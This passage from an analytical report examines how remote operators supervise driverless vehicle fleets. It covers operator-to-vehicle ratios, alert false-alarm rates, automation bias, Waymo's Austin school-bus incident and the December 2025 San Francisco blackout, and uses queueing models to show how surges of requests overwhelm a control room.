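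The work is also less busy than the number of robots suggests. The fleet's 20 robots operate 14 hours a day and cover about 7,000 kilometres a month in total, or roughly 0.8 kilometres per robot per hour. If a robot travels at a walking pace of 5 kilometres an hour, only three or four are moving at any time on average, while the others are waiting, loading or parked. More are presumably moving at mealtimes.

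The company's best-known figure, that the robots travel 99.2% of the way without human help, also does not translate directly into an operator's workload. It is a share of distance, and a robot that waits at a kerb for ten minutes until someone helps it covers no distance. The remaining 0.8% is about 56 kilometres a month, or less than 2 a day, which suggests that operators spend little time moving robots, though they may spend considerably longer working out why one has stopped.

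The whole fleet has about 20 robots, so one person now looks after essentially all of them. Nobody yet knows whether that person could manage 40. A small robot moving at walking pace is also far less likely than a car to hurt someone, so the company can accept slower responses than a robotaxi service could.

Figures from Cruise, the robotaxi company that lost its California permit after the crash in October 2023, allow a more direct calculation. In November 2023 its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, wrote that the cars received remote assistance 2–4% of the time, and the company said it had about one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. General Motors stopped funding the service in 2024, so these figures are no longer current.

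Fan-out is 1 divided by the share of a person's attention each vehicle takes, so one person could handle at most 33 cars if each needed help 3% of the time. With 15 to 20 cars, an assistant would have been busy 45–60% of the time, below the 70% at which performance tends to suffer. Vogt added that cars resolved many of the requests before anybody looked at them, which would have left the assistants even more spare time. But an average over a whole day doesn't show how busy the assistants were in the busiest hour, and this one includes only the help that cars asked for.

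### Watching twenty vehicles or answering for twenty

Cruise's 15 to 20 cars per operator and Waymo's roughly 43 are ratios for answering vehicles' requests, while Coventry's five to seven is a ratio for monitoring vehicles. The two kinds of ratio have different limits, so the gap between them is not evidence that the researchers were too cautious or that the companies are reckless.

When operators only answer requests, the limit comes from how much work the vehicles send them. If each vehicle makes *r* requests an hour, each answer takes *t* hours, and operators should be busy for no more than a share *b* of their time, one operator can cover

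*n* = *b*/(*r* × *t*) vehicles.

If each vehicle sends one request an hour, each answer takes 45 seconds and the operator is busy at most 70% of the time, one person can handle 56 vehicles. If the same person instead had to watch those vehicles on separate screens for 2 seconds each, a full scan would take almost two minutes, and the operator would miss more than half of all problems that last as long as Coventry's 51-second stops. Fifty-six vehicles is therefore a moderate load for an operator who answers requests, but far too many to monitor this way.

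The two ratios also respond differently when the vehicles improve. If each vehicle requests help every five hours instead of every hour, the formula allows 280 vehicles per operator. An operator who watches the vehicles can take on far fewer extra ones, because there are just as many screens to check and rarer problems are easier to miss. A rising request-answering ratio is therefore mainly evidence that the software has improved, not that people can keep track of more vehicles.

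Some jobs, such as the one in the Scania simulator, combine watching the fleet with helping individual vehicles. An operator who does both can handle fewer vehicles than either limit allows, because they cannot watch the fleet while helping one truck. Legal limits such as China's three vehicles per safety officer are therefore hard to judge unless the rule specifies whether the officer has to watch the vehicles.

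Overload is also harder to detect in operators who watch vehicles than in those who respond to them. If an operator has too many vehicles to respond to, the vehicles wait longer, and the company can see the waiting times in its own records. But an operator with too many vehicles to watch misses problems, and a missed problem that causes no crash may leave no record. To find out how many problems its monitors miss, a company would have to stage some and count how many they catch.

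## Whether alerts and machine advice improve decisions

Companies use software for some of the monitoring to catch more of the problems that operators miss. The software may flag a vehicle that has been stopped for too long, or suggest what to do about it. Whether this improves decisions depends on how often the software is right and on what operators do when it is wrong.

### Pointing, ranking, explaining and recommending

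Suppose three robotaxis stop at about the same time. One is at the traffic cones, one is behind a delivery van, and one has a passenger who has fallen ill. Software can support the operator in four ways, which leave different amounts of the decision to the person:

| Support | Example | What the operator still has to do | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing to a vehicle | A red border appears around one car's picture | Find out what is wrong and how serious it is | The operator neglects a car that has no border |
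| Ranking requests | The car with the ill passenger moves to the top of the list | Deal with each case | An urgent case with a low rating waits at the bottom |
| Explaining a situation | "Stopped behind a van with its hazard lights on" | Decide what to do | The description omits the van driver, who is unloading |
| Recommending an action | "Pass on the left" | Approve or reject the plan | The operator approves a bad plan |

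An operator can check an alert such as a red border by glancing at the picture, but checking a recommendation such as "pass on the left" means studying the van, the oncoming traffic and anyone on foot. That is most of the work the recommendation should have saved. As a system does more for operators, checking it properly takes more effort, and they are more tempted not to.

### Why most alerts are false

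An alert can miss a vehicle that needs help or go off for one that doesn't. Its *sensitivity* is the share of real problems that set it off (the hit rate, *H*, in signal detection theory, not *d′*). Its *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless stops that set it off.

Suppose that 1% of all stops need an operator's help, and that an alert has a sensitivity of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. Over 10,000 stops, it would produce these results:

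| | Needs help | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| No alert | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 alerts, about 16%, are real. There are 99 harmless stops for every one that needs help, so even a small error rate among them produces more alerts than all the real problems together. If a share *p* of stops need help, the alert's sensitivity is *s* and its false-alarm rate is *f*, the share of alerts that are real is

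*sp*/(*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Raising the alert's sensitivity from 95% to 99% increases the share of alerts that are correct only from 16% to 17%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% instead raises it to 49%. Better driving software lowers this share because fewer stops need help. If only one stop in a thousand needed help, the original alert would be right less than 2% of the time.

An alert that is usually false can still be worth having. An operator who spends ten seconds on each alert could check all 590 in about an hour and 40 minutes and find 95 of the 100 problems. Checking every stop at the same rate would take almost 28 hours.

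However, operators may ignore many alerts if most are false. In 1995, James Bliss and colleagues found that most people responded to about the same proportion of alarms as were true. An operator who did this with the alert in the example would open roughly one alert in six. If they couldn't tell which were real, they would find about 15 of the 100 problems.

A company can't judge such an alert by its overall accuracy. Because only 1% of stops need help, an operator who never helped would make the right choice at 99% of stops, compared with 95% for one who always followed the alert. The useful figures are how many real problems the alert misses and how much time operators spend on false alarms. Outsiders can't calculate either for a real fleet without the data that the companies withheld from Senator Markey's office.

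### Following the machine too readily

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. Linda Skitka and colleagues demonstrated two forms of it in 1999 with a simulated flying task. People with a highly but not perfectly reliable computer aid missed more of the events it failed to announce than people with no aid did. Those with the aid also followed some of its wrong instructions, even when other instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

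In the worked example, an operator has good reason to assume that a stop without an alert needs no help. Only five of the 9,410 such stops do, so an operator who checked them all would find no need for help 99.95% of the time, and few people would keep checking. Operators can therefore trust the same alert too little when it sounds and too much when it doesn't.

People miss more automation failures when they are busy. In 1993, Raja Parasuraman and colleagues gave people three flight tasks at once and had a computer handle one of them, with occasional failures. Participants whose computer had constant reliability caught far fewer failures than those whose computer's reliability kept changing. In a second experiment, people who had only the automated task to watch caught nearly all the failures. This is a problem for control rooms, where companies add machine advice because operators have several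 things to do.

### Borders, timers and messages

The Coventry experiment on how many vehicles one person can monitor also tested an alert. Each vehicle's picture had a green border while the vehicle moved. The border turned amber after a ten-second stop, and red if the vehicle could not determine whether it could move again. A text message also explained each stop and, where relevant, indicated that the vehicle possibly or definitely needed assistance.

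Bogg and Birrell expected participants to overlook more stuck vehicles without the amber border. They tested this by omitting it at one vehicle's final stop in each trial, so the colour never changed even though the vehicle stood still for much longer than ten seconds. Handing the vehicle to a colleague was the correct response at only half of these stops.

Participants intervened less often when the amber border was shown, both at stops where intervention was needless and at stops where the researchers wanted it. Both differences were statistically significant.

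Bogg and Birrell suggest that a stationary vehicle gives people a persistent sense that something is unfinished, and that people would rather act than wait. The amber border relieves this pressure to act by giving the impression that the vehicle is aware of the delay.

A simpler explanation lies in the instructions. The researchers intended the amber border to draw attention to vehicles that might be stuck, but they told participants that it meant a stop was probably temporary. Participants who saw amber and left the vehicle alone were doing what the instructions implied. The border also did little to distinguish stuck vehicles from those waiting at a red light, because about 68% of all stops were long enough to trigger it.

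By the last stop of a trial, participants had seen the border change many times, so a border that stayed the same may have looked like a fault. The result shows how people react when an expected cue fails to appear, which could well happen in a real control room. It is weaker evidence about how they would behave with a display that never had such a cue.

Bogg and Birrell recommend that a vehicle send a reassuring message when it is performing as expected, and no message when it is unsure. Operators would then be more likely to step in when they should. But a vehicle that has lost its connection also sends nothing, so operators could not distinguish a lost connection from uncertainty. An explicit message that the vehicle cannot determine whether it is stuck would avoid this problem. With either design, a vehicle that has misinterpreted the scene would still send reassurance. Participants wanted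 more detailed categories of alert, and suggested updates or cabin video to show whether passengers had finished getting in or out.

#### When agreement is a bad sign

The text messages influenced participants more than anything else on the screen. Participants agreed with the vehicle 92% of the time when it asked for help and 94% of the time when it did not. Such high agreement is good teamwork if the vehicle is right.

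Suppose 100 vehicles are stuck, and 90 of them detect this and ask for help. If operators respond to 92% of the requests, they help about 83 vehicles. If they intervene in 6% of cases without a request, they will probably help at most one of the other ten. Together, the operators and vehicles deal with about 83 problems, fewer than the 90 that the vehicles detected by themselves.

This calculation assumes that people follow a vehicle's wrong messages as often as its right ones. That may be too pessimistic, because a good operator would notice some of the mistakes. The published analysis does not separate right messages from wrong ones, so it cannot show whether participants checked the messages or just obeyed them. An experiment could test this by having vehicles send wrong messages at a known rate and measuring how often people reject them.

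### Vibrations instead of more pictures

Unlike an on-screen alert, a vibration doesn't compete with everything else on the screen. The October 2026 study *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* tested whether vibration could replace or supplement visual information. Eighteen students and researchers at Cranfield University in England wore a vest with 40 small motors while monitoring one simulated vehicle or drone at a time.

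After about ten seconds, a tone sounded and up to three other vehicles closed in at 15 metres per second. The vest vibrated for one second at a spot on the back that matched each vehicle's direction. For drones, the front of the vest also indicated whether the approaching vehicle was above or below. Participants then reported how many vehicles had approached, from where and in what order, and rated their awareness and workload. In one condition they had only the screens, in another the vest with the screens switched off, and in a third both.

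| Average rating | Screens only | Vest only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness, ground vehicle (higher is better) | 21.3 | 23.7 | 25.5 |
| Situation awareness, drone | 16.0 | 21.5 | 21.5 |
| Workload, ground vehicle (lower is better) | 4.7 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Workload, drone | 5.4 | 5.5 | 5.8 |

(The paper's text gives 23.7 for the ground vehicle with both kinds of cue, which conflicts with the 25.5 in its own table.)

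Participants rated their awareness higher with the vest even when they could see nothing, which illustrates the weakness of self-ratings such as SART. Someone who has felt three clear vibrations may feel well informed while knowing nothing about what approached. The researchers collected participants' reports of number, position and order but did not publish the accuracy of these reports, so the study does not show that the vest helped participants detect more hazards.

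Compared with screens alone, only the combination of vest and screens reliably improved participants' ratings of how well they understood the situation. The combination also fits the control-room case better, since an operator needs to know both that a person is approaching and who it is. The finding that vibrations added no workload is less certain, because with 18 participants the experiment had less than a 40% chance of detecting a workload effect as small as the one it measured.

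Every trial contained a hazard, a tone announced it, and the vibrations were always correct, so the study can't show how people would respond to a vest that was right 16% of the time. The vest's code would also need changing for a fleet, because a tap on the shoulder naturally signals the direction of a hazard but not which car is involved. Touch may be better suited to a simple message such as "look at the alert list", or to hazards around the one vehicle that an operator is already helping. In pilot tests, sweeping vibrations worked for a single hazard but confused people when several hazards came together, so the researchers used vibrations at single points instead.

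### The school bus in Austin

At about 7.55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required drivers in both directions on the undivided street to stop. A vehicle with an automated driving system passed the bus, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends safety measures.

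An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for an oncoming school bus. Three cars then passed the bus in the adjacent lane. The Waymo car sent its control room the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed before an operator in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and so did the car behind it. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and none crashed.

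The car had stopped correctly before it requested help. Such requests are supposed to add a safeguard, but this one led to the violation. This was the reverse of automation bias, in which people rely too much on machines, because the software acted on a person's mistake.

#### What nobody has established

The operator's answer was wrong, but the reason is unknown. The preliminary account doesn't describe what was on the operator's screen, how long they looked at it or how busy they had been. It happened in daylight and clear weather, so darkness and rain were not to blame. The operator worked in the United States, so this case doesn't directly support the senator's concern about operators abroad.

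Operators who answer wrongly may have misread a poor picture, looked at a different vehicle, misunderstood the question or pressed the wrong button. Sharper video would help with a misread picture but not with a wrong button press, so a wrong answer alone is a weak basis for choosing a remedy.

The NTSB investigators called their account preliminary and wrote that they were still determining the probable cause. The headline in the trade magazine School Bus Fleet, *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), went further than they did. "Human error" would also be an incomplete explanation, because somebody chose the question, the picture and what the car would do with the answer. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months and warned against guessing at root causes before then.

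Other Waymo cars passed school buses for a different reason. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration that a software release in August 2025 had changed how its cars predicted what other road users would do. In some cars that had stopped for a school bus, the software then treated the car as blocking the bus and drove it on to clear the road. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations connected with this behaviour and reported no collisions. By 17 November 2025 it had corrected the software in all 3,067 affected cars.

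The incident with the operator came two months after that correction and was not the only incident after it. The transport safety board has since added a case from 25 March 2026 to its investigation (Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*). In November 2026, the highway safety agency opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo cars because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the correction (Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026)). The agency will examine whether the correction was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

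NHTSA has kept the total number of school bus incidents confidential, and Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). NHTSA does not appear to have published how many of the incidents after the fix involved an operator's answer. If many did, solving the problem would require changes in the control room as well as better driving software.

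### What a yes-or-no question leaves out

Waymo asked two things in one question, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on. "No" is the correct answer for both a city bus and a school bus with its lights off. An operator who saw the bus but could not make out the lights might also answer "No", meaning that they saw no signals. If yes and no were the only choices, that operator had no way to report that the lights were unclear.

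The wording also left out what the car would do next, so "Is this a school bus with active signals?" sounds like a request to label a picture. Asking "May I drive past?" would have reminded the operator that children might be crossing. An answer about the signals can also quickly become wrong, because the bus driver can switch them on just after the operator has looked.

Nor did the question convey that one mistake is far worse than the other. A wrong "Yes" holds the car up for a little while, and a wrong "No" may send it towards a child. If a wrong "No" is *k* times as bad, the car should stay where it is whenever the probability that the signals are on exceeds

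1/(*k* + 1).

With *k* = 100, that is about 1%, so an operator should answer "No" only when at least 99% sure. This is much stricter than the standard people normally apply to a quick question.

The same reasoning suggests how a car should treat the answer. Suppose its own cameras put the probability of active signals at 90%, and that operators give the wrong answer 2% of the time, whichever answer is right. After a "No", the probability falls to

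(0.9 × 0.02)/(0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) = 0.155.

A 15.5% chance that children are boarding is still far above the 1% limit, so the car should wait. If a second operator independently answers "No" as well, the probability drops to about 0.4% and the car can go. But two operators who see the same blurred picture are not independent, so their agreement would be much weaker evidence. The Austin car's confidence in its own detection is not public.

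Narrow questions are quick to answer and spare the operator from planning a route that the car can plan better. An open question such as "What should I do?" would take longer to answer and allow more kinds of mistake. A reasonable compromise is to split the narrow question in two, add "can't tell" as an answer that makes the car wait, and show what the car will do after each reply. For the few answers that could put someone in danger, the car could also ask a second person. This would delay the school-bus cases but not every question about a parked van.

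### Language models that describe and rank

A language model could briefly describe a scene to an operator before they look at the pictures, which might help them understand an unfamiliar street faster. *FleetAgent* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents such a system, built at Purdue University and a Toyota laboratory. For each vehicle, the model describes the scene, comments on the vehicle's plan and gives an urgency score used to rank the vehicles. The score runs from 0 to 10, where 0 means safe and efficient, 5 means safe but inefficient and 10 means immediate danger.

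Each vehicle sends the model its planned path and a list of what its own software has detected, such as lane edges, other road users and their predicted movements. Sending this instead of camera pictures reduces the data from 25 megabytes to about 40 kilobytes. The model takes 4.4 seconds on average to answer. If one processor handled 40 vehicles one after another, one round would take almost three minutes, though the system can also process several at once.

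To test FleetAgent, the researchers took recorded drives and replaced some of the human driver's manoeuvres with unsuitable ones, such as speeding up behind a slower car. Another language model drafted a description and urgency score for each case, and people corrected them. An answer counted as a failure if its urgency score was lower than the corrected one, or more than 2 points higher. FleetAgent failed in 12.1% of cases, compared with 13.6% to 16.1% for the general-purpose models tested, which were from 2024 and 2025.

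That result is less impressive than it may seem, because only 289 of the 1,982 test cases (about 15%) had an altered plan. If the people who checked the scores gave most of the ordinary human driving a 0, a program that rated every case 0 would have failed in only about 15% of cases while finding none of the dangerous ones. The failure rate also gives trivial and serious mistakes equal weight, so rating a 10 as a 9 counts the same as rating it a 0. It doesn't measure how many of the dangerous cases ended up near the top of the list, which an operator would want to know.

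Bad plans would also be much rarer in a working fleet than in the test, so a larger share of the high scores would be false alarms, as in the example with 10,000 stops.

A more basic weakness is that the model works from the vehicle's own detections. If a vehicle fails to detect a person under it, as the Cruise robotaxi did in San Francisco, the description will leave out the person. The operator would then read a fluent explanation that repeats the vehicle's mistake and appears to confirm it. A model that worked from the camera images would be a more independent check, although it would need far more data and could also make errors. Operators could also treat the description as a starting point and always see the images beside it.

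Peng and colleagues tested the system only on recorded data and left studies with operators for future work. No published experiment appears to have measured whether people who supervise driverless vehicles make better decisions with a language model's summaries, rankings or advice. The closest evidence on recommended actions comes from the roadworks experiment, but its vehicles always proposed at least one suitable path, so it could not show how often people would accept a path when every option was bad.

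### Support that adapts to the operator

Some researchers want the amount of help to depend on the operator's state. A system might add cues when the operator has missed something, or hold back minor messages when they are overloaded.

*Eyes on the Mission* (Jei, Demir and Sasangohar, 2026) reports the most relevant test, in which 25 military students commanded a simulated convoy with three drones, using four large displays. An eye-tracker followed where they looked on the main map. When something important changed, such as the loss of a drone, the system gave a cue only if the student had not looked at the relevant part of the map within three seconds. The cue was a message, a colour change or a flashing box. Each student did one mission with these cues and one without, in varied order, and the researchers twice called them away to do something else.

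The students performed significantly better with the cues, and 88% did not notice that the system was giving cues. This is an attractive way to reduce alerts because it omits alerts about things the operator has already seen. It would not change the share of the remaining alerts that were real.

However, the experiment compared gaze-based cues only with no cues, so it doesn't show that following the gaze mattered. Ordinary alerts that appeared every time might have helped just as much. People also look at things without noticing them, as the gorilla experiment demonstrated, and the eye-tracker would count such a look as success. In the simulation, the computer always had the correct answer about what had happened, but a real system would have to detect events itself, and would miss some and raise false alarms.

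Adapting to workload is harder because nobody can observe it directly, so researchers try to infer it from physical signals. *Design and Evaluation of a Collaborative Teleoperation Interface for Multi-Operator Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) recorded blinking, facial temperature and skin conductance while people controlled robots. *Human Supervisor Workload Prediction* (2025) used wearable sensors on people who supervised one simulated aircraft and did four tasks. Its prediction software was trained on workload values that a computer model had calculated from the tasks, so even a perfect prediction would reproduce the model's estimate, which may differ from a particular person's workload that day.

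*AdaptiveCoPilot* (2025) combines such measurements with a language model that guides pilots in a virtual cockpit. It notes that bodily signals are often noisy and hard to interpret, and that the right response depends on which mental capacity is overloaded. A written reminder may help someone whose working memory is full, but it would add to the burden of someone who already has too much to look at.

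Adaptive support may also make people feel better without making the work easier. In *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026), people controlled a pair of robot arms, and one group received help that depended on their emotional state. That group was less frustrated on the first task than another group. But when the task got harder, their average rating of mental workload rose from 6.2 to 8.0, much as the other group's rose from 5.9 to 7.9. Handling objects with robot arms also differs greatly from answering questions about traffic.

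An overload detector would also raise many false alarms. If operators are overloaded 5% of the time, and the detector recognises 80% of those periods but also reacts to 20% of the others, only about 17% of its warnings will be correct. A system that hid information at every warning would mostly hide it from operators who were not overloaded and could have used it. Responses that do little harm when a warning is wrong, such as sending the next request to a colleague, are safer. A company can also tell how busy its operators are from the requests they are handling, without attaching sensors to them.

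## What happens when many vehicles need help at once

Estimates of how many vehicles one person can cover usually assume that the vehicles need help at different times. But in a power cut, a flood or a street event, every vehicle in the area meets the same problem within minutes, so a control room with plenty of operators for an average day can fall far behind.

### Fifteen minutes of extra requests

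Suppose ten operators share a queue and each request takes 30 seconds. Together they can clear 20 requests a minute. Normally 12 arrive each minute, so the operators are busy 60% of the time.

Then the traffic lights fail across a district, and 40 requests a minute arrive for 15 minutes. The queue grows by 20 a minute, leaving 300 requests waiting. When demand falls back to 12 a minute, the queue shrinks by only eight a minute, so clearing it takes 300/8 = 37.5 minutes. The 15-minute surge therefore causes delays for almost an hour. Over that time, the average wait is 7.5 minutes and the longest is 15.

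The surge barely changes the daily average. It adds 420 requests to a normal day's 17,280, which raises the share of the day that operators are busy from 60% to 61.5%. A manager who looked only at that figure would wrongly conclude that the room had staff to spare during the surge.

### What queueing research adds

Call centres often plan their staffing with a formula called *Erlang C*, which gives the probability that a caller has to wait. Let *N* be the number of operators and *A* the average number needed to keep up with the requests. The probability is

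*P* = *W*/(*S* + *W*),

where *W* = (*A*ᴺ/*N*!) × *N*/(*N* − *A*) and *S* = 1 + *A* + *A*²/2! + … + *A*ᴺ⁻¹/(*N* − 1)!.

On a normal day in the example, *A* is 6 and *N* is 10. About 10% of requests have to wait, for 7.5 seconds on average. During the surge *A* rises to 20, and the formula no longer applies because the queue keeps growing.

*Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (Goodall, 2024) shows how far demand in an emergency can exceed average demand. If every vehicle in the United States drove itself and needed five minutes of help once every 397 hours (an interval taken from Waymo's 2018 records), 19,072 operators working in shifts could support them all. But about 147,000 vehicles are on the road in Boston alone at any moment. If an emergency left them all needing a remote driver at once, they would require nearly eight times that number of operators. Vehicles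 that needed help less often would widen the gap, because a company would employ fewer operators for the same number of vehicles.

#### Requests that arrive together

Erlang C also assumes that requests arrive independently. Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, worked out how to staff a remote support centre when requests arrive in batches. They were thinking of a vehicle that sends many simulated versions of the road ahead to different people, but they note that disasters produce batches too. They compare the queue to a reservoir that fills suddenly with rain and drains steadily. A company needs more staff if it aims to have someone free for all of each batch than if it aims to cover at least part of it.

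Requests that arrive in batches can require more operators, even if the average rate stays the same. Suppose the 12 requests a minute arrive in groups of 12, at random moments, and there are always enough operators. Six operators are still busy on average, but the standard deviation rises from 2.4 to 6.2. A company that staffs for two standard deviations above the average would need 19 operators instead of 11.

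#### Requests that expire

Vehicles resolve some requests by themselves before an operator answers. If vehicles in the example resolved their waiting requests after ten minutes on average, the queue would peak at about 155 instead of 300 and clear in 11 minutes instead of 38. Companies can't count on this in a blackout, because the traffic lights stay out. A vehicle that gets past one unlit light may also send a new request at the next.

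When a vehicle needs someone to take control immediately, any wait is a failure. *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (2021) uses a related formula to calculate the share of requests that arrive when every operator is busy. With normal demand, that share is about 4% with ten operators, and getting it below 1% takes 13. During the surge, more than half of the requests would arrive when all ten operators were busy.

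#### Cases that grow harder

A robotaxi at a dark junction may at first need only a quick confirmation from an operator. Ten minutes later, cars may be close behind it and others stuck across its path, so the operator has more to understand and fewer ways to get it out.

*The snowball effect of customer slowdown in critical many-server systems* (Selen, Adan and colleagues, 2015) analyses this problem mathematically, drawing on evidence from hospitals. Patients who wait too long for an intensive-care bed tend to stay longer once they get one, which delays the patients behind them. In an example with 15 beds, where anyone who had to wait needed 40% more time in care, the average number of patients waiting or in a bed rose from 10.8 to 34.5.

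The same effect could keep a control room from recovering after a surge. Suppose that requests in the earlier example take 60 seconds once they have had to wait. The ten operators can then clear only ten a minute, while 12 arrive. The queue therefore keeps growing after demand returns to normal, even though the same staff easily handled that demand before the surge. *Multiclass Queue Scheduling Under Slowdown* (2025) describes such systems as *metastable*, meaning that they can settle into long queues as well as short ones. To shorten the queue, a company has to add operators or remove requests.

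Nobody appears to have published measurements of how much harder a stranded robotaxi becomes to help. The doubling is only an illustration, but in this example even an increase from 30 seconds to 50 would stop the queue from shrinking.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo and the city agree on what caused the robotaxi delays but disagree on how serious the delays were.

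#### Waymo's account

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes wait for an operator to confirm that it is safe to go.

Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. Some signals had failed by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 3 p.m. Waymo started returning cars to the depot because its own buildings had lost power. At about 5 p.m. confirmation requests rose far above usual, and answers slowed. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 p.m. and resumed it the next day.

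Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post from the week of the blackout, reported that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It attributed the delays to a "concentrated spike" in requests, which created a backlog.

According to the filing, 829 cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and after the rest, someone retrieved it. Waymo added that some of the stops were unrelated to dark signals. Even counting all of them, the cars crossed more than four dark signals for every long stop. A fleet can therefore overwhelm its operators even when its cars handle most junctions well.

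#### The city's account

San Francisco's supervisors, the city's elected legislators, held a hearing on 2 March 2026. According to a summary by the county transportation authority (SFCTA), more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled. That figure seems to count stops rather than cars, since only 829 cars were in the area and The Voice of San Francisco reports that some stopped more than once.

The city's more serious complaint was that Waymo cars hindered emergency services. SFCTA reports that at least three did so, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. In January, Waymo's lawyer had described the stops in front of emergency vehicles as few and "of short duration" in the California Public Utilities Commission's *Prehearing Conference* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with a 40-minute delay, but Waymo also said then that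 it was still reviewing its logs.

The city and Waymo give similar counts of vehicle retrievals. The city counted at least 63, including at least two by emergency crews. Waymo's spokesperson counted 64, including two by emergency crews and the rest by Waymo's own roadside staff or tow trucks, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

Waymo's hotline for emergency services, which had a separate queue, failed at the same time. City dispatchers called it 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on hold. The mayor, who contacted Waymo's executives directly, got through almost immediately. Waymo apologised for the poor communication. Delays on the hotline matter because an emergency crew can identify a dangerous blockage before the company does and needs to report it.

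#### Were there too few operators?

Waymo's explanation implies that its operators received more requests than they could handle, but Waymo has not published how many requests arrived or how long the cars waited for answers. It had about 70 operators on duty worldwide in February 2026. If it had as many in December, and all of them were free and qualified to answer, they could have given each of the 829 cars one 30-second answer in about six minutes.

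One round of requests therefore can't explain the delays. The cars probably sent more requests at later junctions, and answers may have taken longer as the streets filled up. The operators also had to help cars in other cities. A Waymo spokesperson initially also blamed the blackout's effect on local connectivity, according to a news story on LightSource, but the company's later filing does not mention this. If poor connections slowed the answers, extra operators would have helped less.

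Koopman told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars started having trouble. The distinction is less clear than he suggests, because the requests came from the software's cautious rule about asking for confirmation.

### Cars that block one another

Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, noticed that some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he argues that treating each vehicle as independent may handle this badly, because operators may have to free certain cars before others.

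If five robotaxis are queued in one lane at a dark junction and their requests reach operators in random order, there is an 80% chance that the first answer goes to a car stuck behind another. That car may send another request if its path is still blocked a minute later. An operator who answers the front car first may free all five with one answer, because the others can then approach the junction normally.

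Smith was speculating about the cause, and nobody has published how Waymo's software ordered its queue that evening. He also suggested that poor queue management could make delays compound beyond what a shortage of operators would cause. The queueing research makes this plausible, since the other cars can become harder to help while an operator is answering the wrong one.

### Five ways to shorten the queue

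A company can reduce the number of requests, answer them in a better order, add operators, withdraw vehicles or make one decision for many of them. The table applies each remedy to the worked example. The times count from when arrivals return to 12 a minute, except in the last row, where they count from the decision.

| Change | Most requests waiting | Time to clear them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 38 minutes |
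| Vehicles send a quarter fewer requests during the surge | 150 | 19 minutes |
| Operators answer urgent requests first | 300 | 38 minutes, but urgent cases wait less |
| Five reserve operators work from the start | 150 | 8 minutes |
| Five reserve operators join after ten minutes | 250 | 14 minutes |
| Withdrawing vehicles ends the surge after five minutes | 100 | 13 minutes |
| One decision answers all blackout requests after five minutes | 100 | 4 minutes |

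#### Fewer requests

Waymo introduced the confirmation rule when its fleet was small, and told the Commission that the rule had worked in smaller blackouts. It has since updated its cars to cross dark junctions more decisively. This reduces the control room's work without adding staff, but it also removes a human check. The change is safe only if the cars were usually right when they asked for confirmation, which only Waymo can determine, from its own records.

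Companies can also avoid sending vehicles to places where they are likely to need help. *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help* (2026) compares ways of assigning work to two hospital robots. A method that accounted for how much help the robots would need led to 6.5 calls to staff a day, compared with 16.5 for a method that didn't, though the wait per call rose from 5.0 to 6.3 minutes. A robotaxi company could similarly stop accepting rides into a blacked-out district while continuing to serve the rest of the city.

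#### Triage

*Triage* means deciding which cases to handle first. Waymo told the supervisors that it had created a triage system for operational problems. Triage can prevent the worst consequences of a long queue, such as an ambulance waiting behind a robotaxi whose request for help is 200th in line, but it doesn't shorten the queue.

A sensible order would put cars that block emergency vehicles first, then those that block other traffic or other robotaxis, and leave cars at the kerb until last. *Multiclass Queue Scheduling Under Slowdown* shows that the best order also depends on which cases become harder with time. The software has to detect these conditions from the cars' data, or operators must spend time looking at requests just to sort them.

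#### Reserve staff

Rudin and colleagues recommend floating staff who can join whichever team is busiest, as cross-trained nurses do in a hospital system in Los Angeles. For example, rider support staff could learn to confirm that a traffic light is out. But in a citywide emergency, riders are also calling, so both teams may be short of staff.

Reserve operators need to arrive quickly. In the example, waiting ten minutes for five extra operators adds 100 requests to the queue at its peak. Avoiding any queue would take 20 operators from the start, and on a normal day they would be busy only 30% of the time.

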